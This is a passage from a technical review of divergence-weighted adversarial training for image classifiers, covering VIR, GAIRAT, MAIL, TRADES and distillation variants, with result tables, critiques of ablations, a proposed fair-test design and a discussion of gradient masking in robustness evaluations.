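VIR-AT applies the weight to standard adversarial training, so each example's loss is w · CE(q, y). VIR-TRADES applies it only to the KL penalty, so the loss is CE(p, y) + c · w · KL(p‖q).

| Setting | VIR-AT | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| α, the scale of S_v | 7 | 8 |
| γ, how fast S_v falls with confidence | 10 | 3 |
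| β, the lowest possible weight | 0.007 | 1.6 |
| c, the strength of the penalty | – | 5 |

Training lasts 115 epochs, and every weight is 1 until epoch 76. The learning rate, which scales each update, drops by a factor of ten at epoch 75 and again at epoch 90, so the weights start to vary just after the first drop.

The constant β keeps robust examples in play. In GAIRAT, which counts attack steps, the weight for a count of k out of 10 is

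(1 + tanh(−1 + 5(1 − 2k/10))) / 2

GAIRAT's weight is 0.88 for a count of 3, 0.12 for a count of 5 and about 0.000006 for an example that withstands all ten steps. GAIRAT therefore gives almost no weight to the examples that look safest, while in VIR no weight can fall below β.

VIR does not backpropagate through the divergence in the weight. Otherwise, an update could lower the loss by shrinking the weight instead of improving the prediction. Fakorede and colleagues mention only the divergence here, but the same reasoning applies to S_v, so the calculations below treat the whole weight as fixed.

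### What the published settings do

The two versions of VIR use the same formula but distribute weight very differently. The next table gives the weights for three levels of clean confidence and three divergence scores.

| Clean confidence p_y | Divergence | VIR-AT weight | VIR-TRADES weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 1.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.181 | 3.23 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.704 | 8.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0079 | 1.67 |
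| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0157 | 2.26 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.042 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0070 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0074 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.0087 | 2.68 |

At a divergence of 0.5 nats, lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the weight 24-fold in VIR-AT but only 1.7-fold in VIR-TRADES. In VIR-AT, divergence has little effect on the weight of confident examples. At a confidence of 0.9, a 40-fold increase in divergence raises the weight by about a quarter. An example with confidence 0.9 would need a divergence of about 200 nats, far outside any realistic range, to match the weight of one with confidence 0.3 and divergence 0.5, whereas in VIR-TRADES it would need only 3 nats.

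So most of the spread in VIR-AT's weights comes from differences in confidence. The divergence strongly affects the weights only for examples that are already difficult for the network.

In the linear model from the earlier section on label changes, an attack lowers the true class's logit margin by 2 on every picture. The MART column gives the factor 1 − p_y, and the ARoW column gives 1 − q_y.

| Margin, before → after | Prediction, before → after | Score | MART | ARoW | VIR-AT | VIR-TRADES |
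|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 2 | right → right | 0.073 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.0070 | 1.63 |
| 1 → −1 | right → wrong | 0.462 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.0092 | 2.01 |
| −1 → −3 | wrong → wrong | 0.273 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.137 | 2.57 |
| −3 → −5 | wrong → wrong | 0.053 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.238 | 1.97 |

The second picture is the only one whose prediction the attack changes from right to wrong, and it has the highest divergence score. VIR-AT gives it less than a tenth of the weight of either misclassified picture. The picture with the lowest score gets the highest weight, 26 times that of the second. VIR-AT therefore behaves much more like MART than its use of divergence suggests. VIR-TRADES gives the second picture more weight than the fourth but less than the third.

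A designer may want to give a high weight to an image that the network confidently misclassifies, since the network has yet to learn it. But the image may be mislabeled or impossible for the network to learn, a risk that a later section discusses.

### The squared penalty inside VIR-TRADES

In VIR-TRADES the same divergence appears twice, once in the weight and once in the penalty. Write D for KL(p‖q). With the weight as a fixed number, the gradient of the penalty is

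c · (S_v D + β) · ∇D = ∇[ c · (½ S_v D² + β D) ]

where S_v counts as a constant on both sides. An update therefore follows the same gradient as if the loss contained a squared KL term plus an ordinary one. With the published settings, the two together are 2.5 S_v D² + 8D.

The squared term concentrates training on the examples with the largest divergences. The scores from the two attacks on the cat picture differ by a factor of about 14, but their squares differ by a factor of about 190. For small changes in the logits, D grows with the square of the change, so D² grows with the fourth power.

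The two terms contribute equally to the gradient when S_v D = β, which happens at a divergence of 0.49 for a confidence of 0.3 and at 2.98 for a confidence of 0.9. Below those divergences the ordinary term contributes more, so for most high-confidence examples VIR-TRADES is close to TRADES with a larger penalty.

The size of that penalty complicates comparisons with TRADES. From epoch 76, every example has a KL coefficient of at least 5 × 1.6 = 8, while the TRADES baselines in the same experiments used 4 for ResNet-18 and 6 for the larger network. A stronger penalty can by itself raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues raised the corresponding setting of ARoW from 2.5 to 5 on ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.66% to 51.33% and clean accuracy fell from 85.30% to 82.53%. Some of VIR-TRADES's advantage over TRADES may therefore come from the higher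 coefficient. A TRADES run that switched to a coefficient of 8 at epoch 76 would help separate this effect from that of the per-example weighting.

### Weights that don't average to one

Weights are meant to change how much examples count relative to each other, but if they don't average to 1, they also change the size of the whole update. The published VIR algorithm adds up the weighted losses without dividing by the total or average weight, so this side effect should occur if the experiments followed the algorithm exactly. This is an inference from the formulas, because Fakorede and colleagues don't measure the effect.

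For VIR-AT the effect could be large. In a batch where every divergence is 0.5 and confidence is 0.3 for half the examples and 0.9 for the other half, the average weight is 0.094. All weights are 1 up to epoch 75, so the loss gradient and the learning rate both fall to roughly a tenth at almost the same time. Together, these changes reduce the loss's influence on each step to around a hundredth of its earlier level.

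Smaller example weights reduce the effective step size, but they also make weight decay stronger relative to the loss, by about ten times in this batch, because decay acts on the parameters directly and isn't scaled by the example weights. Any difference between VIR-AT and standard adversarial training could therefore reflect slower learning and relatively stronger decay as well as the choice of examples. In VIR-TRADES, the weights scale only the penalty and not the loss on clean inputs, so they shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness instead.

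Dividing each weight by the batch average would remove the effect on the overall scale. In the example above, VIR-AT's weights would become 1.92 and 0.08, and VIR-TRADES's would become 1.27 and 0.73. Each example's weight would then depend on the rest of its batch, which adds some noise. A simpler control is to multiply every loss by the same number, the average weight that VIR produced at that stage of training.

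### Weighting by the teacher's response

Adversarial distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large robust teacher on inputs that include perturbed examples. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that stronger teachers can produce weaker students. With one standard distillation method on CIFAR-10, a teacher with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%.

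They trace the problem to attacks that fool the student but barely affect the teacher. The teacher then gives the true class almost all the probability, so its output says little more than the label does, and the student overfits. To identify these cases they compare two divergences. Let t be the teacher's output on the clean input, t_S its output when the perturbation comes from an attack on the student, and t_T its output when the attack targets the teacher itself. An example is transferable if

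KL(t_S‖t) ≥ KL(t_S‖t_T)

An example is transferable if the student's perturbation leaves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its clean output. About 98% of training examples were transferable for the weaker of the two teachers and 20% for the stronger.

The method, SAAD, weights each training example by the entropy of t_S, which measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability. An output of (0.95, 0.05) gets a weight of 0.20, and one of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets 1.03. SAAD doesn't use divergence as the weight because computing t_T would require a second attack on a large network.

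Lee and Chung motivate this substitute with a lower bound. The difference between the two divergences is at least H + ln m, where H is the entropy of t_S and m is the smallest probability in t_T. But with K classes, H is at most ln K and m is at most 1/K, so the bound is never above zero. It therefore can't show that any example is transferable, and the support for using entropy comes from the experiments.

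With the stronger teacher and a ResNet-18 student, SAAD reached 50.34% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier distillation method and 46.46% for TRADES without a teacher. It led by only 0.14 points with a teacher whose examples mostly transfer, which is expected if the weights help by suppressing uninformative outputs. A variant also uses the complement of the weight to train the student on the teacher's clean output where the perturbed output is uninformative. This raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 points. SAAD's weights don't average to 1 either, so confident teachers also shrink the updates.

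### Weighting by inverse divergence

An attacker can have a reason to reverse the weight. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, look for a single perturbation that fools a network on almost any image, without using real images to find it. They add random noise to the current perturbation, cut out and enlarge random regions of the result, and use these as stand-ins for images. Each stand-in gets the weight

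w = 1 / KL(p‖q)

A low divergence means the perturbation hardly affects that stand-in, so the attack should concentrate on it. For the two scores of the cat picture, 0.373 and 0.027, the weights would be 2.7 and 37. VIR does the reverse because it trains the defender, but both methods put more weight where their current solution is failing. The inverse grows without limit as the divergence approaches zero, so a stand-in that the perturbation doesn't affect could dominate the rest. Lee, Song and Son do soften the probabilities with a temperature of up to 10, depending on the network.

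Another problem is that their printed loss contains ln(wA), where w is the weight and A is the strength of the network's internal response, which the attack tries to increase. Since ln(wA) = ln w + ln A, a fixed weight adds only a constant and has no effect on the gradient. If the program did differentiate through the weight, the extra term would push the divergence down, the opposite of what an attack needs. Yet Lee and colleagues report that on a ResNet-152 network, reweighting raised the share of images whose label the perturbation changed, though on two other networks reweighting alone sometimes lowered it. The most likely explanation is that their code applies the weight outside the logarithm.

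## What the experiments show about divergence weighting

The most direct test of divergence weighting is still the 2023 study that introduced VIR. Fakorede and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They also trained the larger WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. They ran every experiment with four random seeds and tested the trained networks against several attacks, from single-step FGSM to AutoAttack.

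The table gives average accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AT stands for standard adversarial training, and PGD takes 100 steps.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.12% | 51.58% | 47.92% |
| GAIRAT | 83.33% | 54.91% | 32.89% |
| MAIL | 84.32% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| VIR-AT | 84.59% | 56.42% | 48.21% |
| TRADES | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| VIR-TRADES | 82.03% | 54.86% | 51.03% |

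GAIRAT and MAIL both beat standard adversarial training by more than three points under PGD. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT trails it by 15 points and MAIL by nearly four, for reasons covered in a later section. VIR-AT beats standard adversarial training by 4.84 points under PGD but by only 0.29 under AutoAttack, less than the standard deviation of 0.35 between runs of the baseline. VIR-TRADES beats TRADES by 2.71 points under AutoAttack, far more than the variation between runs, but loses about 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

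MAIL can also be combined with TRADES, but Fakorede's team tested it only with standard adversarial training, so the table has no direct comparison for VIR-TRADES.

### PGD gains that AutoAttack removes

The same pattern holds on the other datasets. The next table shows the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from adding VIR's weights to each base method. PGD takes 20 steps on TinyImageNet and 100 elsewhere.

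| Dataset and network | VIR-AT vs AT, PGD | VIR-AT vs AT, AutoAttack | VIR-TRADES vs TRADES, PGD | VIR-TRADES vs TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +4.84 | +0.29 | +2.79 | +2.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | +5.37 | +0.04 | +2.75 | +1.46 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +3.49 | −0.02 | +1.86 | +1.42 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | +6.78 | −0.03 | +3.39 | +4.42 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | +2.69 | +0.36 | +2.93 | +1.87 |

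VIR-AT gains between 2.7 and 6.8 points under PGD but at most 0.36 points under AutoAttack. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the AutoAttack gain is about four of the 10,000 test images. VIR-TRADES keeps at least half of its PGD gain under AutoAttack in every row. Its best result is on SVHN, where clean accuracy falls from 92.14% to 89.24%. On TinyImageNet, MART reaches 19.23% under AutoAttack, which is higher than either version of VIR.

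VIR-AT improves accuracy much more under PGD than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so usually does less damage than PGD. On WideResNet-34-10, standard adversarial training reaches 54.45% under PGD and 60.12% under Square Attack, a gap of 5.7 points. VIR-AT reaches 59.82% and 60.51%, a gap of 0.7 points. GAIRAT does worse under Square Attack (51.97%) than under PGD (57.09%), which Fakorede and colleagues take as a possible sign of gradient masking.

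By contrast, VIR-AT gained about 1.5 points on the same network under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. But AutoAttack is the more demanding test, and its results are consistent across all five rows.

VIR gives more weight to the classes on which adversarial training performs worst. On CIFAR-10, cats receive the largest total weight and cars the smallest, and accuracy under PGD improves for the harder classes. However, almost any measure of difficulty would give cats more weight than cars, so this doesn't show that the divergence part of the weight is responsible.

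### Each part of the weight on its own

To separate the two parts, Fakorede's team trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with divergence alone as the weight, and again with the confidence factor alone.

| Base method | Weight | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | None | 84.12% | 51.58% | 47.92% |
| AT | Divergence only | 83.90% | 51.17% | 47.95% |
| AT | Confidence only | 84.35% | 54.50% | 45.48% |
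| AT | Full VIR weight | 84.59% | 56.42% | 48.21% |
| TRADES | None | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| TRADES | Divergence only | 86.59% | 49.71% | 46.77% |
| TRADES | Confidence only | 77.95% | 54.21% | 49.95% |
| TRADES | Full VIR weight | 82.03% | 54.86% | 51.03% |

In standard adversarial training, weighting by divergence alone makes almost no difference. It raises AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.03 points, which suggests that the score by itself does not identify the examples that most need training. Weighting by confidence alone raises accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD but lowers it by 2.4 under AutoAttack, a pattern similar to that of GAIRAT and MAIL. Only the full weight improves on the baseline under both attacks.

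In TRADES, weighting by divergence alone raises clean accuracy by 3 points and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.5. Weighting by confidence alone improves accuracy under both attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The full weight, which combines the two, gives the highest robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy much less than confidence alone does. Fakorede and colleagues conclude that neither part is enough for TRADES and that they work best together.

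#### The missing floor

The rows differ in more than the choice of score because, according to the formulas in the study, the single-part weights also leave out β, the constant that keeps every full VIR weight above a minimum. In TRADES, this changes the strength of the whole penalty. If an example has a divergence of 0.1 and the penalty multiplier is 5, as in VIR-TRADES, weighting by divergence alone gives a KL coefficient of 0.5. The coefficient is 4 in the TRADES baseline and at least 8 in the full method.

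A penalty that weak would by itself raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, whichever examples it favoured. The confidence-only run has the opposite problem, because its coefficient rises from about 2.7 at a clean confidence of 0.9 to 6.6 at 0.6 and 16 at 0.3, which makes the penalty much stronger on difficult examples. The TRADES half of the ablation therefore can't separate the usefulness of each score from the effect of the penalty's strength.

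The study also includes a run of VIR-AT with β set to zero, which allows a closer comparison for standard adversarial training. In that run, each example's weight is exactly the confidence factor times the divergence.

| Weight in standard adversarial training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 54.50% | 45.48% |
| Confidence × divergence | 57.20% | 47.32% |
| Confidence × divergence + 0.007 | 56.42% | 48.21% |
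| Confidence × divergence + 0.1 | 53.52% | 48.17% |
| None | 51.58% | 47.92% |

Multiplying the confidence factor by the divergence adds 2.7 points under PGD and 1.8 under AutoAttack, which is the best evidence in the study that the divergence contributes. Under AutoAttack, the product is still 0.6 points below unweighted training and matches it only with the small constant. A constant of 0.1 makes the weights more even, which removes most of the PGD gain and leaves AutoAttack accuracy unchanged.

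#### Why divergence might help only in combination

The linear model from earlier sections suggests that the divergence may help by limiting how much weight goes to confident mistakes. If the network misclassifies two clean pictures, one with a logit margin of −1 and the other with a margin of −3, VIR-AT's confidence factor gives the second about nine times the weight of the first. The second picture has a much lower divergence because the network is confident in its mistake, so multiplying by the divergence reduces the ratio to 1.8.

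If that were the whole effect, a simple cap on the confidence factor would work just as well, without a divergence score. Alternatively, among examples with similar confidence, those with higher divergence may be more useful to train on. The ablation can't distinguish these two explanations. A run with shuffled scores could, but the study doesn't include one.

Unnormalised weights complicate the ablation less than expected from the formulas, at least for standard adversarial training. The divergence-only weights also don't average to one. If the average score was 0.2, the loss gradients shrank to a fifth of their size from epoch 76, yet accuracy hardly changed. Smaller late updates may do little harm in this setup. Or they may have done some harm that a better choice of examples offset, which only a run with equally small constant weights could rule out.

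### How much comes from tuning

Fakorede and colleagues describe their choice of settings as heuristic, but they also tested ten combinations of α and γ, the two settings of the confidence factor, for VIR-AT. AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 47.70% to 48.25%, so no combination clearly improved on the baseline's 47.92%. PGD accuracy varied more, from 54.38% to 56.68%.

Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest with α = 1, compared with the published setting of α = 7. At α = 1, an example with confidence 0.3 and divergence 0.5 has about 4.5 times the weight of one with confidence 0.9 and the same divergence. At α = 7, the ratio is 24, but these much more unequal weights brought no benefit under this stronger attack.

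The sweep for VIR-TRADES helps show how much of its advantage comes from a larger KL coefficient. With α = 1, an example with a divergence of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.63 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.80 at a confidence of 0.3. At this setting, the weights are nearly constant for most examples, so the method is close to TRADES with a coefficient between 8 and 9.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
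|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, coefficient 4 | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| VIR-TRADES, α = 1 | 82.10% | 54.07% | 50.08% |
| VIR-TRADES, α = 7 | 82.05% | 54.52% | 50.52% |
| VIR-TRADES, α = 8 (published) | 82.03% | 54.86% | 51.03% |

The run with nearly constant weights gains 1.76 points under AutoAttack, about two thirds of the 2.71 points that VIR-TRADES gains. It also loses almost as much clean accuracy as VIR-TRADES. A stronger penalty would produce both changes, so most of VIR-TRADES's advantage on this network probably has little to do with which examples get more weight.

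The other 0.95 points appear as α rises from 1 to 8. This is a generous upper limit on the contribution of the varying part of the weight, because a larger α also raises the average penalty. Raising α from 5 to 7 adds 0.09 points, while raising it from 7 to 8, the published setting, adds 0.51. Such a large gain from such a small change may be partly luck. Fakorede's team mention no separate validation images for choosing settings. If they compared settings on the test images, the best result would tend to overstate the method's performance on new images.

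### More data, and the current scale of results

A method that helps on a small dataset may add nothing once training data is plentiful. Fakorede and colleagues tested this by training a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20 million extra generated images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 91.56% | 66.23% | 62.42% |
| VIR-AT | 92.69% | 67.98% | 62.95% |
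| TRADES | 90.33% | 65.74% | 63.03% |
| VIR-TRADES | 89.73% | 67.23% | 64.31% |

VIR-TRADES gained 1.28 points under AutoAttack and VIR-AT gained 0.53, both several times the standard deviation between runs. This is VIR-AT's largest gain under AutoAttack in the study, and its clean accuracy also rose by more than a point. The VIR-AT result is worth repeating because it is the best sign that weighting can help standard adversarial training. For VIR-TRADES, the stronger penalty could still explain the gain, because the team kept the settings from the smaller experiments.

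The extra data and longer training mattered much more than the divergence weighting. Without generated images, TRADES reached 53.09% with WideResNet-34-10, about ten points less than the slightly smaller network trained with them.

Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for the 8/255 budget, MeanSparse has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, with a WideResNet-94-16. The newest CIFAR-10 models in that list date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on the same leaderboard, also a WideResNet-94-16. Both networks are much larger than any used in the VIR experiments. VIR-TRADES's best result is 11 points below MeanSparse's, but the gap is weak evidence about the weighting itself because the networks differ so much in size.

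### Later comparisons

No independent team appears to have repeated VIR's ablation. Some of the follow-up work comes from the same team that developed VIR, including the 2024 method that sets budgets from clean outputs and a reweighting paper by Atsague (2025).

Later figures for the rival methods differ considerably from those in the VIR study. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 37.70% for GAIRAT and 39.60% for MAIL, using a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. The VIR study reports almost five points less for GAIRAT and almost five points more for MAIL. Both papers put the two methods well below the usual result for standard adversarial training, so the main conclusion about them holds. But since published figures for the same method can differ by almost five points, a lead of one or two points means little unless the same team ran both methods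 with the same code.

*Robust Alignment* also includes CIFAR-100 figures for GAIRAT and MAIL on ResNet-18 that match the VIR study's almost exactly. The paper took these figures from earlier publications, so they aren't a replication.

#### A loss function designed by an AI agent

A recent case involves a weighted KL loss that an AI agent wrote. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, set AI agents 140 tasks that call for new machine-learning methods. In the adversarial-training task, an agent could change only the attack used in training and the loss. The networks, the optimizer and the attacks used for evaluation stayed fixed. The agent running on the model Qwen 3.6 Plus proposed the loss

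CE(p, y) + w · CE(q, y) + 6w · KL(p‖q), with w = 1 − q_y

Here w is one minus the probability of the true class on the perturbed input. The agent's notes describe the weight as a novel extension of MART, but ARoW used the same factor, apart from a constant, on its KL term in 2023. The divergence is a penalty in this loss and isn't used to compute the weight, so the case doesn't test divergence weighting.

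Among the submissions from five AI models, this one did worst on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The expert reviewers suggest that the weighting helps on harder problems and makes training unstable on easy ones. That may be right, but the submissions differed in their attacks and losses as well as their weights. GPT-5.4, for example, combined a margin-based attack with weights based on clean confidence and the logit margin. The review also includes no accuracy figures and no results from a run without w.

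### Designing a fair test

A better experiment would hold everything fixed except the weights. The program would divide each weight by the batch average, so that no method gains from a larger or smaller update. The experiment would then compare VIR's full weight with four alternatives:

- Constant weights. Every example gets the same weight. In TRADES, the coefficient equals the average that VIR's weights produce at that stage of training.
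- Shuffled scores. The program computes VIR's weights after randomly exchanging the divergence scores of examples with similar clean confidence.
- A capped confidence factor. The weight has a floor and an upper limit but doesn't include the divergence.
- Rival rankings. The program sorts examples by clean margin, perturbed margin or loss, and hands out the same set of weights in that order.

The shuffled run would test the two explanations for why divergence helps the confidence factor. Shuffling scores among examples of similar confidence preserves the lower average score of confident mistakes but removes any information about individual examples. If the shuffled scores worked as well as the real ones, there would be no reason to measure each example's divergence. The rival rankings would test whether divergence is a better measure than a margin. The published comparisons with GAIRAT and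 MAIL can't show this because those methods also distribute their weights differently.

These runs needn't take much compute. VIR's weights are all 1 until epoch 76, so for each seed, all the variants of one base method could start from the same saved network and train separately only for the last 40 of 115 epochs. Sharing a starting point would also remove some of the variation between runs.

Four seeds are too few to reliably detect differences as small as VIR-AT's. If accuracy varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, an experiment needs about twelve runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. With four runs of each, it has that chance only if the difference is about 0.6 points or more.

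The baselines need as much tuning as the new method, including a sweep of the TRADES coefficient up to at least 8. Lyu and colleagues set a useful example by fixing the number of epochs and the batch size for all methods and accepting a task only if each baseline reproduces its published performance in their code. Their results also show the danger of tuning on the final test. When automated search optimized methods for visible settings, scores on those settings held steady or rose, but performance on a hidden setting declined. Researchers testing divergence weighting should therefore choose α, β and γ on images held out from training, evaluate on the test images only once, and include at least one dataset that was not used for tuning.

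The final evaluation should use all four AutoAttack attacks on the full test set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits one of the attacks and tests on a quarter of the images, so it reports accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. This difference is larger than VIR-AT's gain under AutoAttack in any of its experiments without generated images.

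## When the attack produces a false score

The divergence score is a lower bound on the worst divergence within the perturbation budget, so a weak or blocked attack can give a vulnerable image a low score. VIR then gives that image less weight, so later updates do less to correct the model's weakness on it.

The error can be large. In the VIR study, GAIRAT's accuracy was 54.91% under PGD but 32.89% under AutoAttack, so at least four in ten of the images it classified correctly under PGD had an adversarial example that PGD missed.

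### How gradient masking works

PGD relies on the slope of the loss at its current point, and gradient masking makes that slope useless or misleading. Here is an invented two-class example:

1. The clean picture has a logit margin of 2. In one direction, the margin stays at 2 for the first five brightness levels and then falls, reaching −2 at level eight.
2. PGD starts three levels along. The slope in this direction is zero, so small ripples in the loss decide where the attack goes.
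3. The attack climbs a ripple and stops at a margin of 1.9.
4. The score is 0.0005 nats. At level eight it would have been 1.523.

The gradient can also vanish because the logits are very large. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds it to zero. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 17, and the other probabilities round to zero once the gap reaches about 100. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network on which almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant during the attack made PGD much more effective.

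On other networks the slope exists but leads to one of many small peaks, so the attack's success depends on its starting point. If one random start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a hundred starts have about a 10% chance of finding one, and ten thousand will almost certainly find one.

Training on a single-step attack can produce an extreme case called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255 reached 84.89% clean accuracy but 0% under AutoAttack. Training at 4/255 gave 61.58% under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) notes that the training objective does not get worse when robustness disappears, so monitoring the loss does not reveal the failure.

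A simple way to test an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. The attack can then replace the picture entirely, so it should bring accuracy to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one ResNet-20 network still had 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every brightness value by the full 255 levels.

### Why penalizing the difference can cause masking

A penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed outputs is computed only at the point the attack found. Training can lower this penalty by making the output steady across the whole perturbation budget, or by changing the loss surface so that the attack stops at a harmless point. The second may need a much smaller change to the network.

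Ordinary adversarial training has the same loophole, as the FGSM case shows. The KL attack used in TRADES may be more exposed to it, because it follows the slope of the penalty itself. Near the clean picture, that slope is approximately Hr, where H is the matrix from the quadratic formula and r is the current perturbation. Training that lowers the divergence near the picture shrinks H, which also shrinks the useful part of the slope. Ripples then have more influence on the signs that PGD follows. This argument rests on the formulas, but it is a good reason to also check a TRADES network with a cross-entropy attack, since that loss can have a clear slope even at the clean picture.

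### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known failure of this kind involved a penalty very similar to the divergence score. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added the squared distance between an image's clean and perturbed logits to the training loss. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy under attack with pairing, compared with 3.9% with adversarial training. The attacks were targeted, meaning that they tried to produce a particular wrong label, and they took at most ten steps.

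Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Even with the original evaluation code, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. The loss surface around some pictures was bumpier than on an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan's team accepted the result for the released network but said their published figures came from unreleased networks.

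*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested a wider range of networks, including some trained with two methods from the original paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of random pairs of clean pictures similar, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The table gives accuracies on 1,000 MNIST pictures with a perturbation budget of 76.5/255, which is usual for that dataset.

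| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Under the strongest attack, the two methods that need less computation lose almost all their apparent robustness. Adversarial logit pairing keeps most of its robustness but loses its lead over plain adversarial training and falls behind it. It does somewhat better on CIFAR-10, where a network trained with pairing but no other adversarial training keeps 10.7% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for one trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that adversarial pairing may provide some real robustness, though far less than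 Kannan's team had reported.

The logit-squeezing network kept 54.1% accuracy on MNIST under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients. SPSA therefore missed adversarial examples for about half the images, so a single attack of this kind cannot replace restarts.

### Unstable runs of TRADES

TRADES penalizes differences in probabilities rather than logits and has a much better record. But in 2024, researchers reported that some unstable TRADES runs produce networks whose PGD accuracy is unusually high relative to their AutoAttack accuracy, possibly because of gradient masking. On such a network, a divergence score computed with PGD would probably understate the vulnerability of many images.

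Unstable runs were more likely with a weaker penalty, smaller batches and a higher learning rate, and on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The effect of the penalty is surprising because a stronger penalty increases the incentive to defeat the attack, which on its own should make masking more common. A possible explanation is that a weak penalty does too little to smooth the output across the perturbation budget while the loss on clean images keeps raising the network's confidence. VIR-TRADES, with its KL coefficient of at least 8, may be less prone to masking than TRADES with a low coefficient.

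#### Warning signs

The researchers traced the problem partly with the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021). It measures how much more loss the attack could gain from where it stopped, if the loss continued in a straight line. For a clean picture x, a perturbed picture x′, a budget ε and a gradient g at x′, it is

c = ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| − Σᵢ gᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

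If two brightness values have gradients of 0.03 and −0.01 per level, and the attack has raised both by the full budget of 8 levels, c is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16. Only the second value is at the wrong edge of its allowed range. Moving it down by 16 levels would add 0.16 to the loss and reduce c to zero.

A high FOSC means the attack stopped too early or got stuck. A low one is less informative, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes. The FGSM-trained network might also have a low FOSC if the attack reaches the edge of the budget in a direction that looks best locally.

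Other summaries of an attack's progress have the same weakness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded 20 steps of PGD on small networks trained on photographs of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps to failure distinguished the networks better, but it depends directly on whether the attack succeeds. These measures can help locate a problem, but researchers still have to run stronger attacks.

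One clear sign of a false score is that a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, as Square Attack did against GAIRAT. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the attacks on each image, since an average can hide a small group of images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

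#### The repair and later work

Some unstable runs recovered on their own, which suggested a way to repair the others. When the FOSC rises above a threshold, the training program adds Gaussian noise to the inputs. The noise may help by shifting the training inputs slightly, so that the network can't rely on a loss surface that blocks the attack only around the original picture. The researchers also suggest changing the settings or retraining when a run goes wrong.

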